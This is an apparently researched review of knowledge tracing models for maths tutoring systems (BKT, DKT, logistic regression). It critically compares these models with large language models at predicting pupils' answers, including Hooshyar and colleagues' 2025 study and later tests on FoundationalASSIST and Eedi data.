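In the first line, xₜ is the latest answer, hₜ₋₁ is the old hidden state and hₜ is the new one. The second line turns the new hidden state into yₜ, which lists, for each skill or exercise, the predicted probability that the pupil would answer it correctly next. The Ws and bs are numbers that the network learns in training. The function tanh keeps its results between −1 and 1, and σ keeps its results between 0 and 1. Piech and colleagues' main results come from a long short-term memory network, a more elaborate version that better retains information over many answers.

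In training, the network predicts each pupil's next answer, and a loss measures how wrong the prediction was. If the network predicted a probability p of a right answer, the loss is −log p when the answer is right and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong. A prediction of 80% gives a loss of 0.22 if the pupil answers correctly and 1.61 if not. Training adjusts the Ws and bs to reduce the total loss over all answers. At each step, the loss includes only the prediction for the question the pupil answered next, so the predictions for all the other skills are not checked against an answer.

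This design lets DKT learn patterns that BKT cannot represent, for instance that pupils who can order decimals can usually order fractions, but it also makes the model very hard to interpret. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, calculate that DKT needs about 250,000 adjustable numbers for 50 skills, while BKT needs 200.

### Predicting answers and measuring knowledge

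DKT predicts whether a pupil will answer correctly, which is different from whether the pupil knows the topic. A pupil who knows nothing about a topic still has a 25% chance of guessing the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, and a pupil who knows it well will sometimes slip. BKT estimates mastery separately from the chance of a right answer. In the example above, a pupil whose estimated mastery is 0.98 has a predicted chance of a right answer of 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.20, or about 0.89. Because of slips, that chance can never exceed 0.90, so a tutor that applied the 0.95 threshold to predicted answers instead of mastery would never move a pupil on.

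DKT has no separate estimate of mastery. Its hidden state presumably contains something like one, but *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) notes that a pupil's level of mastery cannot be read from it. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) works around this by averaging DKT's predictions over all the questions a pupil answered on a skill. This is reasonable, but the average also depends on how hard those questions were.

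The models that best predict a pupil's next answer are not necessarily the best at predicting scores on a later test, according to work by Scruggs and colleagues from 2020 and 2023, cited in *Predicting Students' Future Success*. For example, a tired or distracted pupil may get the next answer wrong but still remember the material next week.

In *Going Online* (2021), Zhang and Maclellan found a case in which correct predictions made a tutor useless. Their simulated pupils, programs that learn from examples and feedback, worked through a fractions tutor with up to 80 problems of each of three types. The study compared methods for deciding when each simulated pupil had practised enough. For adding fractions with different denominators, BKT stopped after about 11 problems, the three-in-a-row rule after about 17, and DKT after about 78. For each of the two easier types, DKT stopped after fewer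 than three problems.

The tutor checked DKT's predictions between problems, when the pupil's next action would be the first step of a new one. Pupils cannot enter the answer's denominator at that point, because other steps come first. DKT correctly predicted a near-zero chance of success, but the tutor therefore treated the skill as unlearned. When the pupil reached the denominator step, the prediction jumped to a more sensible level.

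Developers could probably fix this by using only the predictions made at steps where the skill applies. Zhang and Maclellan say that earlier researchers missed this flaw because they used single-step questions, whereas most problems in tutoring systems have several steps. BKT was not perfect either, as it stopped practice somewhat early on the hardest skills. When practice ended, the simulated pupils had only an estimated 73% chance of getting the answer's denominator right.

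### Estimates that waver or move the wrong way

Some of DKT's predictions are odd even when the tutor uses them properly. Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, noticed that its prediction for a skill sometimes fell after a right answer on that skill, or rose after a wrong one. They measured how often predictions moved in the right direction and built a modified version, DKT+, to correct the problem. The table gives the share of updates that went the wrong way, calculated from their measure and excluding updates that left the prediction unchanged.

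| Data | Wrong-direction updates, DKT | Wrong-direction updates, DKT+ | AUC, DKT | AUC, DKT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009, school maths | 35% | 28% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ASSISTments 2015, school maths | 19% | 9% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ASSISTments Challenge, school maths | 44% | 35% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Engineering statics, college | 63% | 26% | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The AUC columns show how well each model ranked right answers above wrong ones, and the two models are almost equal. A developer who looked only at AUC would therefore miss that one model moved its estimates in the wrong direction far more often than the other.

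Yeung and Yeung blame the loss, which scores only the prediction for the next question. In the 2009 data, pupils often met a question on ordering decimals and then one on ordering fractions. If they got the decimals question wrong, they got the fractions question wrong 82% of the time. DKT could therefore reduce its loss by lowering its prediction for fractions after a mistake on decimals, without also lowering its prediction for decimals. DKT+ adds a penalty for predictions that contradict the answer the pupil has just given.

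The 63% for engineering probably exaggerates the fault. In that dataset, the labels identify 1,223 individual exercises instead of skills, and students gave about 570 answers each on average. They can't have repeated many exercises, so training rarely tested what DKT predicted for an exercise that a student had just done. The school figures are more relevant to a tutor. Some of the rises after wrong answers may be legitimate, since pupils can learn from a mistake, as BKT also assumes, but that can't explain why predictions fall after right answers.

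DKT's predictions also fluctuate. In the 2009 data, each answer changed the predictions by an average of 8 percentage points across all skills, including those unrelated to the question. Most predictions for a pupil tended to rise or fall together, so a wrong answer in one topic lowered the estimates for many others. DKT+ cut the average change to 2 points. Yeung and Yeung say they do not know how low it should be, because some skills are related.

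### Whether DKT is more accurate than BKT

DKT became popular because its first results were much better than those of earlier models. Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 on data from ASSISTments, an online maths tutor for schools, compared with 0.67 for BKT and 0.69 for the best earlier result. On data from Khan Academy, DKT scored 0.85 and BKT scored 0.68.

The reported gap on ASSISTments was much too large. Khajah and colleagues obtained 0.73 for ordinary BKT, and suspect that Piech and colleagues had calculated BKT's score by a less favourable method than DKT's. Letting BKT model forgetting, which gives recent answers more weight, raised its score to 0.83. Across four datasets, BKT did about as well as DKT on average when it accounted for forgetting and differences in pupils' ability and automatically grouped similar exercises.

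The data were also faulty. Gervet, Schneider and colleagues note in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (2020) that the ASSISTments file contained duplicate rows, which inflated DKT's advantage because a model can easily predict an answer it has just seen. Khajah and colleagues used the same split of the data, so the duplicates probably helped their version with forgetting as well. Yeung and Yeung removed the duplicates and got 0.82 for DKT.

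Gervet and colleagues then ran the broadest comparison, on nine datasets. DKT was the most accurate on five and logistic regression on the other four. Logistic regression is much simpler. It adds up weighted factors, such as the difficulty of the question and the pupil's past right and wrong answers, and converts the total into a probability. DKT tended to be more accurate when there were data from many pupils or when the exact order of answers mattered. The extended BKT was less accurate than both, and took days to train on large datasets while the others took under two minutes.

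This counts against Khajah and colleagues' conclusion that BKT can match DKT, but it doesn't restore DKT's original lead. Other work also favours simpler methods. *Back to the Basics* (2016) found that extensions of item-response theory, the method for scoring conventional tests, outperformed neural networks. *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing, Surpassing Deep Learning* used software to choose the facts for logistic regression, a task that usually takes an expert, and reports higher accuracy than deep learning. In *Knowledge Tracing Models in Educational Data Mining*, Das Adhikary, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of model and found logistic regression still competitive, though they allowed only two minutes of training on an ordinary computer, which favours simple models.

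If a tutor acts directly on a model's probabilities, calibration may matter more than small differences in AUC. Gervet and colleagues found that even the most accurate models were severely biased on some datasets, and warned that this bias makes them less suitable for choosing what a pupil does next.

### The first few answers

Knowledge tracing is weakest when a pupil starts practising a skill. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, measured this on FoundationalASSIST, a newer set of ASSISTments data from 2019 to 2024. They used the four most practised skills, such as unit rates and scale drawings, and 4,743 pupils who had each worked on at least eight problems. The table shows AUC for predictions of the first, second, third and eighth answers on a skill.

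| Model | 1st answer | 2nd | 3rd | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DKT | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

BKT cannot distinguish between pupils on the first answer because it gives them all the same prior. Its score is slightly below the 0.50 expected from guessing, probably because of how the test worked. The researchers divided the pupils into five groups and predicted each group's answers using data from the other four. If one group happened to contain stronger pupils, the others were weaker, so BKT gave the stronger group a slightly lower prior.

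DKT does better when a pupil starts a new skill because it can use the pupil's answers on other skills. Khajah and colleagues had found that, in the older ASSISTments data, pupils' average accuracy on the skills they had already practised correlated at 0.39 with their accuracy on the next skill. But DKT has no answers to use when a pupil has just joined the tutor.

From the third answer on, DKT's lead was only 0.02 to 0.03. Most of its advantage therefore came from the first two answers, as an earlier study of the 2009 data also found. Neither model was very accurate, even by the eighth answer.

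The type of question affected scores more than the choice of model. DKT scored 0.81 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 0.70 on multiple-choice questions with one right option, while BKT scored 0.77 and 0.65. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pupils may guess more on multiple-choice questions, which would make their answers weaker evidence of what they know.

The results may be worse for rarer skills, since these four skills had far more data than most. The results also suggest that a developer who wants estimates a teacher can understand loses little accuracy by choosing BKT, as long as the tutor has something better than a shared prior for the first question or two. A short test at the start or the pupil's record on related skills could provide that.

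## The 2025 test of a language model against deep knowledge tracing

In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar and colleagues tested a language model in the role that knowledge tracing plays in an intelligent tutoring system. The language model and a small deep knowledge tracing (DKT) network each received a pupil's record of right and wrong answers and predicted whether the next answer would be right. DKT's predictions were clearly better. Hooshyar and colleagues also argue that DKT's estimates moved sensibly from one answer to the next while the language model's did not. The evidence for this is much weaker, because DKT's estimates often moved the wrong way.

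### The data

The answers came from ASSISTments, the online maths tutor, in the 2009-10 school year. Most knowledge tracing research on that year uses a file of "skill builder" exercises, which pupils repeat until they get several right in a row. Hooshyar and colleagues used a less commonly used file from the same year, which, according to ASSISTments, mainly covers problem sets that pupils complete in a fixed or random order. They kept only questions with a single skill label and dropped pupils with fewer than three answers. This left 450,146 answers, 58% of them right, by 7,981 pupils on 149 skills.

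These data count an answer as wrong if the pupil's first attempt was wrong or the pupil asked for help, according to ASSISTments' *2009 2010 assistment data*. ASSISTments also marks every open-ended written response as correct. The files include "scaffolding" problems, which support a pupil through a main problem. Hooshyar and colleagues do not mention removing the open-ended responses or the scaffolding problems.

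They randomly assigned 80% of the pupils to training, 10% to validation (deciding when to stop training) and 10% to the final test. No pupil was in more than one group, so the test measured how well each model predicted the answers of new pupils.

The three groups together contain 7,231 pupils and 408,411 answers, which is 750 pupils and 41,735 answers short of the processed total. Hooshyar and colleagues do not explain the gap. Dropping pupils with very few answers can't be the reason, since the missing pupils had about 56 answers each, the same as the average pupil. If they are a random tenth of the pupils, as this suggests, their absence would hardly affect the comparison, because every model was tested on the same 724 pupils.

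### The models

The DKT network was a gated recurrent unit, which is somewhat simpler than the long short-term memory network in the original DKT. Its hidden state had 128 numbers, and with 149 skills, a network of this design has about 113,000 parameters. Hooshyar and colleagues treat the network's predictions for each skill as mastery estimates.

The language model was Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024 with about 8 billion parameters, though the paper's download link is for Llama 3.1, a slightly later version. The prompt listed the pupil's earlier answers in order. Each line gave a quiz number, the skill and the result, for example a correct answer to quiz 3948, on adding and subtracting integers. The prompt ended with the number and skill of the next quiz. It did not include the text of any question or anything the pupil had written.

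The model could reply only with 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A language model gives every possible next token a score before it chooses one, and the researchers calculated probabilities from the scores of these two tokens. If z₁ is the score for 1 and z₀ the score for 0, the usual conversion is

P(right) = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the score for 1 is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Calculating the probability from the scores is better than asking the model to write a percentage, because the percentages that language models write are often poorly calibrated.

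Hooshyar and colleagues tested the model zero-shot, meaning without further training, and again after fine-tuning it on the training pupils' records. They used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA at their chosen setting trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

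### Predicting the next answer

| | DKT | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Correct predictions | 75% | 64% | 72% |
| Share of wrong answers predicted | 64% | 20% | 64% |
| Share of right answers predicted | 83% | 95% | 78% |

DKT had the highest AUC, and fine-tuning closed more than half of the gap between the language model and DKT. The fine-tuned model correctly predicted as many of the pupils' wrong answers as DKT did, but it also more often predicted a wrong answer when the pupil answered correctly. Hooshyar and colleagues give no margins of error, though with 724 test pupils a difference of 0.06 in AUC is unlikely to be due to chance.

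The zero-shot model's 20% means that it missed four out of five coming mistakes, which looks very poor for a tutor, but the figure depends on the cut-off. The paper calls wrong answers the "low performer" class, although the figure does not concern weak pupils. A prediction counted as "right" if the probability was above 50%. The zero-shot model's probabilities were so high that it predicted about 89% of the test answers would be right, when only 59% were.

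Hooshyar and colleagues also calculated the best cut-off for each model, which they define as the one that maximises the share of right answers predicted plus the share of wrong answers predicted. It was 0.88 for the zero-shot model, 0.62 for the fine-tuned model and 0.58 for DKT. They do not report what share of wrong answers the zero-shot model predicted at 0.88, but it must have been more than 20%. A developer could therefore fix part of this problem by moving the cut-off, but the AUC would stay low because it does not depend on the cut-off.

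DKT also trained far faster, taking 51 seconds on a modest graphics processor, while fine-tuning Llama took 198 hours on much more powerful hardware. Fine-tuning on that scale is a serious obstacle for a small developer, but it is mostly a one-off task. Once trained, Llama got through the 43,470 test answers in about 29 minutes, or 0.04 seconds each, which is easily fast enough for a tutor.

### Whether DKT's score is typical

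DKT's AUC of 0.83 is high compared with other published results. *pyKT* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that published AUCs for DKT on the skill builder file range from 0.73 to 0.82. *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (Saputra, 2026) obtained 0.73 to 0.75 with a similar small network on two versions of that file.

DKT's score of 0.83 may be high because Hooshyar and colleagues used a file that is easier to predict, for instance because it includes open-ended responses that are always correct. Repeated rows inflated some earlier scores but probably not this one. The skill builder file repeats a question for each skill it involves, and Hooshyar and colleagues kept only single-skill questions. Whatever the reason, a school could not expect 0.83 from DKT in general.

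The comparison included no simpler model, so it isn't clear that the result is due to DKT itself. On ASSISTments data from 2015, Saputra gave a recurrent network and a logistic regression the same 20 previous answers, in order, and the logistic regression was very slightly more accurate. The 2025 result probably shows the value of training a small model on pupils' answers, and other small models might have done as well as DKT.

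The ranking holds on at least one other dataset. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, used answers from an online learning platform and found that DKT predicted 71.8% of them correctly. A fine-tuned Llama model with only 1 billion adjustable numbers predicted 71.0% correctly, and the language models without fine-tuning reached at most 66.5%. So fine-tuning seems to bring even a very small language model close to DKT, at least in accuracy.

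### Errors early and late in a pupil's work

Hooshyar and colleagues split each pupil's answers into early, middle and late parts and counted errors at each model's best cut-off. They also classed pupils as steady if their answers switched between right and wrong fewer than two times, and as fluctuating otherwise.

| Errors | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating pupils: DKT | 31% | 30% | 27% |
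| Fluctuating pupils: Llama, zero-shot | 41% | 40% | 38% |
| Fluctuating pupils: Llama, fine-tuned | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Steady pupils: DKT | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| Steady pupils: Llama, zero-shot | 39% | 29% | 25% |
| Steady pupils: Llama, fine-tuned | 36% | 18% | 25% |

The paper emphasises early errors as the most harmful. DKT made the fewest of these, but its lead over the fine-tuned model was only 2 percentage points for fluctuating pupils and 6 for steady ones. At the end, it led by 7 and 13 points. DKT improved with more data on a pupil's work, while the fine-tuned model did worse at the end than in the middle.

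This late decline may be the more worrying result for a tutor that pupils use all year. Hooshyar and colleagues say that language models have difficulty with long histories, which would explain the decline, but they did not test whether a shorter history would have helped.

The figures for steady pupils are less impressive than they look, because a program that always predicted a repeat of the last result would be wrong at most once per pupil after the first answer. The steady group must consist largely of pupils with short records or with nearly all their answers right or nearly all wrong, since a pupil who answers 60 questions and gets 58% of them right will almost certainly switch between right and wrong answers more than once.

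### Measuring how the estimates move

A tutor acts on each new estimate, so it matters how the estimates change as well as how accurate they are on average. Hooshyar and colleagues used two measures. Volatility is the average size of the change in a mastery estimate from one attempt at a skill to the next. If P₁ to P_T are the estimates at T attempts, then

volatility = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ |Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁|, added up from t = 2 to t = T

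The wrong-direction rate, which the paper calls inconsistency, uses the same changes but ignores their size:

ΔPₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁

wrong-direction rate = number of changes whose sign contradicts the answer / number of changes

Suppose two programs track a pupil who answers five questions on one skill, and each program gives an estimate after every answer. The estimate should rise after a right answer and fall after a wrong one, and a change in the opposite direction counts as a contradiction.

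| Answer | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1. right | 60% | 60% |
| 2. wrong | 50% | 30% |
| 3. right | 55% | 70% |
| 4. right | 52% | 90% |
| 5. wrong | 58% | 50% |

Program X's estimates change by 10, 5, 3 and 6 percentage points, so its volatility is 24 / 4 = 6 points, or 0.06. The last two changes go the wrong way, since the estimate falls after a right answer and rises after a wrong one. Its wrong-direction rate is therefore 2 / 4, or 50%. Program Y's estimates change by 30, 40, 20 and 40 points, so its volatility is 0.325. All four changes go the right way, so its wrong-direction rate is 0%.

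Low volatility is therefore not a merit by itself. Program X looks calm but half of its updates contradict the evidence, and a program that gave every pupil 58% forever would have a volatility of zero. Program Y overreacts to single answers, but at least it reacts to them. These are the results for the real models:

| | Volatility | Wrong-direction rate |
|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.1075 | 0.4061 |
| Llama, zero-shot | 0.1157 | 0.5012 |
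| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.2945 | 0.4525 |

The zero-shot model's estimates were about as steady as DKT's, but they moved in the right direction no more often than chance. Fine-tuning improved the direction a little but more than doubled the size of the changes. An average change of 29 points between attempts would make it hard to use any fixed mastery threshold, because a pupil could easily be above it after one question and below it after the next.

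### DKT also moves the wrong way

DKT scored best on both measures, yet 41% of its updates went in the wrong direction. The abstract still credits it with "stable, directionally correct mastery updates". DKT's lead over the fine-tuned language model was less than 5 percentage points. The study sets no pass mark for either measure, and one that accepted a rate of 41% but rejected 45% would be hard to justify. If a tutor must at least assess students accurately and stably, these figures suggest that plain DKT falls short too.

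Yeung and Yeung had reported this weakness in 2018 and built DKT+ to reduce it, but Hooshyar and colleagues used plain DKT. A comparison with DKT+ would probably have made the language model look worse, and it would have been a better guide to what a developer should use instead.

In a later paper, *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, the same group (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the problem. They tested plain DKT on the answers of Estonian sixth-graders and found wrong-direction rates of 44% to 46%. They then added simple rules to a related network, so that two right answers in a row counted as evidence of mastery and three wrong ones as evidence against it. This version had lower wrong-direction rates (36% to 41%) but higher volatility (0.17 to 0.18, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for plain DKT).

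In that paper, Hooshyar and colleagues interpret the higher volatility as a sign that the model responds to meaningful evidence, and Program Y shows why that is reasonable. But in the 2025 study they had counted high volatility against the fine-tuned language model. That criticism may still be fair, because that model's estimates swung much more and moved the wrong way more often. To treat volatility as a fault in one model and a strength in another, though, they would need to explain how much a good estimate should move.

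### Whether a wrong direction is really wrong

The wrong-direction rate is based on the assumption that a mistake must always lower mastery, which isn't true even in BKT. The assumption is especially doubtful in these data, where asking for a hint counts as a wrong answer, because a good hint may well make the pupil more likely to get the next question right. The paper gives only a total for DKT's contradictions, but it would help to know how many were rises after wrong answers and how many were falls after right ones.

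Another problem is that questions on other skills can change DKT's estimate between two attempts at the same skill. The volatility formula compares consecutive attempts at a skill, and the wrong-direction rate appears to use the same changes. In these problem sets, a pupil may answer many other questions between those attempts, and DKT revises its estimates for all skills after every answer. Suppose a pupil gets a question on Pythagoras' theorem right and then fails five questions on fractions. DKT may raise its estimate for Pythagoras after the right answer and then lower it after the wrong ones. By the next Pythagoras question, the estimate could be lower than before, and the wrong-direction rate would count this as a contradiction.

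Yeung and Yeung had avoided this by comparing the estimate for a skill immediately before and after an answer on that skill. Plain DKT's estimate moved the wrong way 35% of the time on the 2009 skill builder data. The data files differ, so this figure isn't exactly comparable with the 41%, but DKT evidently has a problem even when only one answer comes between the two estimates.

It is also unclear which answer the researchers compared with each change. The 2025 paper refers to the pupil's observed response, which suggests the answer that caused the change. In the later paper, Hooshyar and colleagues define the measure by the "subsequent response", but their example is an estimate that rises after a mistake.

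The difference could be large. Suppose Program Y started at 50% and a researcher listed each estimate beside the answer it was meant to predict. The estimates beside the five answers would be 50%, 60%, 30%, 70% and 90%. The rise to 60% would now be beside a wrong answer, the fall to 30% beside a right one, and the rise to 90% beside a wrong one. Program Y's wrong-direction rate would be 75% instead of 0%, although its behaviour had not changed. If the study calculated the rate this way, even a model that always responded sensibly could have a high rate, and the 41% would not mean that DKT moved its estimates in the wrong direction after 41% of answers.

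This doesn't reverse the ranking, since all three models were scored on the same measure, but it means the percentages can't show how often any of them would mislead a tutor.

### One pupil's estimates

Hooshyar and colleagues illustrate the difference with heatmaps, grids in which colour shows the estimated mastery of each skill after each answer. They chose one test pupil and followed 45 steps. By their count, DKT made 9 inconsistent updates and the fine-tuned language model made 19, including 9 in the first half.

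DKT's estimates mostly changed gradually. When the pupil answered a run of questions on Pythagoras' theorem, the estimate rose after the right answers, dipped after a mistake and then recovered. The language model's estimates were more erratic. The pupil got three questions in a row right on multiplying and dividing integers, but the model's estimate rose after the first, fell to 50% after the second and went back up to 85% after the third. A tutor relying on that 50% estimate might have sent the pupil back to practise a skill they were doing well at.

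One pupil's results can illustrate these errors but can't show how common they are, and the researchers don't explain how they chose this pupil. If each step counts as one update, DKT's 9 errors in 45 steps give an error rate of 20%, half its rate across all pupils. The language model's 19 errors give a rate of 42%, close to its overall rate. So either DKT did unusually well on this pupil, or the researchers counted errors differently in the heatmap.

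DKT's smooth lines may not be evidence that it tracked each skill well. Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, found that DKT tends to learn a pupil's general ability instead of tracking each skill over time. They also found that an untrained recurrent network could do about as well as a trained DKT model. A model that mainly tracks general ability could predict answers well and produce tidy heatmaps, but would be of limited help in deciding whether a pupil should practise fractions or negative numbers.

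The study had no separate test of what pupils knew, so it can't show whether either model's mastery estimates were valid. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* notes that classic BKT is the method with extensive evidence of this type, because its estimates have predicted pupils' scores on later tests. The study did not include BKT in its comparison.

### How far the result extends

According to the formula in the paper, DKT received only the skill and the result, while the language model also received the quiz number. Pupils had answered each quiz about 60 times on average in the training data, so the fine-tuned model could have learned which quizzes were hard. It still did worse despite this extra information, which makes DKT's win more convincing.

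More importantly, though, the test left out the text that language models are good at using. A quiz number is meaningless to a model that has not trained on the data. Without the question, the model can't tell an easy problem from a hard one, and without the pupil's working it can't tell a slip from a misunderstanding. Hooshyar and colleagues deliberately withheld this text to find out whether a language model could follow learning from the sequence of results alone. That is a fair scientific question, but an LLM tutor normally has the text of the conversation. Tests that supply the question text, which the next section covers, are closer to actual tutoring.

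The model was also small and old. Hooshyar and colleagues picked it because earlier studies had found that it adapted better in tutoring tasks than some newer and larger models. But a model can write helpful replies without being good at predicting answers, so those studies don't show that it was the best model for this test. Its size may not be the main obstacle, though, because in *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), much larger open models did only slightly better than guessing at a similar task.

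Hooshyar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one language model on one dataset, that full fine-tuning might have improved its performance more than LoRA did, and that they left out fairness, privacy, explainability and other parts of responsible AI. They do not list the missing question text or DKT's own wrong-direction rate as limitations.

The experiment gave an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 only a list of pupils' results. Even after 198 hours of fine-tuning, the model predicted their next answers less accurately than a tiny network trained for the purpose. A developer who already has thousands of pupils' answers on file therefore has a good reason to train a small model on them instead of using a language model to make the predictions. This finding is narrower than the paper's title, which refers to large language models in general, and its abstract, which concludes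 that LLMs alone are unlikely to match established intelligent tutoring systems. The experiment involved no tutoring, so it can't show whether pupils learn less from an LLM tutor than from an older system.

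## Results with newer models and full question text

The language model that Hooshyar and colleagues tested was small and did not have the question text, so a larger model with the full text might have done better. Researchers have since tried both changes. Language models with no training on pupils' answers still usually do worse than knowledge tracing models trained on answers from thousands of pupils, but language models often do better when there are only a few dozen or a few hundred pupils to learn from.

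The first tests gave language models little information. *Towards Modeling Learner Performance with Large Language Models* (Neshaei, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 only the number of the next question and the pupil's totals of right and wrong answers. On three datasets, its AUC was no better than that of simple rules, such as predicting whichever result, right or wrong, the pupil had had more often. Fine-tuning a GPT-3 model raised AUC by about 0.2, enough to match or beat standard BKT, but DKT and two other trained models still did better.

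### A test that includes the questions

Most public records of pupils' answers leave out the questions, usually for licensing reasons. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that includes them. It contains 1.7 million answers by 5,000 pupils to 3,395 maths problems on ASSISTments, mostly for grades 6 to 8, and records exactly what each pupil entered. In one problem, pupils work out how many batches of a spice mix a cook can make with 9 cups of chilli powder if each batch needs 3/4 of a cup. The answer is 12. A pupil who enters 27 has probably multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the 4.

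Worden and colleagues tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 500 of these pupils. Each model received a pupil's full record of at least 50 answers, then a new question with its correct answer. It had to predict whether the pupil would get the question right and what answer the pupil would enter. None of the models was fine-tuned for the task.

| Model | AUC | Correct predictions | When the pupil was right | When the pupil was wrong |
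|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.559 | 56.2% | 68.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 0.555 | 55.8% | 63.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 0.539 | 54.0% | 56.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.512 | 52.3% | 85.4% | 12.6% |

A program that always predicted a right answer would have scored 51.3%. Llama behaved much like that program and failed to predict seven out of eight wrong answers. (Its last two figures imply about 50% correct predictions overall, so one of its results must be slightly off.) Longer records did not help, as the models' AUC stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 whether they saw 50 earlier answers or 400.

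These scores look much worse than the 0.64 to 0.76 that Zhang and colleagues got from DKT on the same dataset, but the two tests aren't comparable. From each run of ten problems, Worden and colleagues took the first one the pupil got right and the first one they got wrong, which makes prediction much harder. If one pupil gets nine in ten questions right and another gets four in ten, a program that always predicts success for the first pupil and failure for the second will be correct 75% of the time on ordinary data. In this sample, each pupil contributes roughly as many right answers as wrong ones, so the same program will be correct only about half the time.

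The sampling therefore removed most of the benefit of knowing a pupil's general ability, which is much of what DKT learns. DKT would presumably have scored lower too, but Worden and colleagues did not run it on this sample. The models also had to answer 1 or 0 instead of giving a probability, which probably lowered their AUC because a yes-or-no answer does not show the model's confidence.

The result still matters for tutoring. A tutor can usually establish fairly soon whether a pupil is strong or weak, but to choose the next problem it needs to predict which problems that pupil will get wrong, and these models could barely do so.

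### Predicting wrong answers and judging questions

The four models predicted the pupil's exact entry 36% to 44% of the time, although most of the questions have no list of options. This was largely because the models predicted the correct answer and the pupil gave it. When the pupil entered a wrong answer, the models predicted that answer only 4% to 14% of the time. Pupils can make many different mistakes on one question, so even this rate is better than nothing, but a tutor could rarely use such predictions to prepare an explanation in advance.

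Worden and colleagues also asked the models about pupils in general:

| Task | Range across the four models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the harder of two problems | 64% to 69% | 50% |
| Pick the problem that discriminates better | 31% to 47% | 50% |
| Pick the most common wrong option | 36% to 48% | 36% |
| Pick the least common wrong option | 21% to 40% | 36% |

The models were best at judging difficulty. They picked the harder problem 74% to 80% of the time when the gap in difficulty was large, but only 55% to 57% of the time when it was small. They had some success in picking the most common wrong option, although GPT-OSS did no better than guessing. Only Qwen3 Instruct beat chance at picking the least common one. Its lead over chance was 4 points, which could easily be luck with 236 questions.

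A problem discriminates well if stronger pupils usually get it right and weaker pupils usually get it wrong. A tutor learns more about a pupil from such a problem than from one that everybody gets right or that pupils often guess correctly. All four models did worse than chance at recognising these problems, so their mistakes were consistent. GPT-OSS would have been right 69% of the time if it had reversed all its choices.

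Worden and colleagues suspect that the models treated difficulty as a sign of good discrimination, when in these data harder problems often discriminated less well. This fits the results for GPT-OSS, which was the best of the four at judging difficulty and the worst at judging discrimination. A tutor that used a model's judgement to choose diagnostic questions might therefore do worse than one that chose at random. Developers with enough recorded answers can avoid the problem by calculating discrimination from them, as Worden and colleagues did to score the models.

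### Accuracy, delay and cost at Eedi

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared language models with knowledge tracing models, using pupils' answers from Eedi, an online maths platform. They trained the knowledge tracing models on 12,800 pupils and tested all the models on 1,600 others, except Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which they tested on only 200 because of daily usage limits. Each model saw a pupil's first ten answers and predicted the next 40. The language models could also read the questions and answer options.

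Two of the knowledge tracing models, DKT and SAKT, received only question numbers. The third, Eedi's own SemKT, uses a small language model to convert the text of each question and notes on common misconceptions into numbers. Eedi does this once and stores the results, which a small network then uses to make the predictions.

| Model | Correct predictions | Seconds per pupil | Yearly cost for 100,000 pupils |
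|---|---|---|---|
| SemKT | 72.8% | 0.23 | $1.73 |
| SAKT | 72.7% | 0.10 | $0.75 |
| DKT | 71.8% | 0.09 | $0.68 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 1,599 | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 128 | $1,230 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6% | 3,299 | $24,741 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 3.1 | $2,322 |
| Baseline | 66.5% | none | none |

Without fine-tuning, no language model beat the baseline. But the best knowledge tracing model beat it by only about six percentage points, and was wrong about more than a quarter of the answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the baseline as the average success rate for each question, but its scores are exactly those of a program that always predicts that the student will answer correctly. A baseline that used each question's success rate would probably have scored higher, which would have made the knowledge tracing model's lead smaller.

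Accuracy also understates how well the language models did, because a model can score 66.5% without ever predicting a mistake. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report an F1 score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. On this measure, GPT-4o mini scored 0.58, well above the baseline's 0.40 and almost level with the fine-tuned Llama's 0.59. SemKT was still clearly ahead, at 0.67.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues reported far higher delays and costs for Llama and Qwen than a school would face, because they ran both models on a computer with four processor cores and no graphics chip, making one prediction at a time. Their fine-tuned Llama took about 40 seconds per prediction, while a Llama model eight times as large took 0.04 seconds on better hardware in Hooshyar and colleagues' test.

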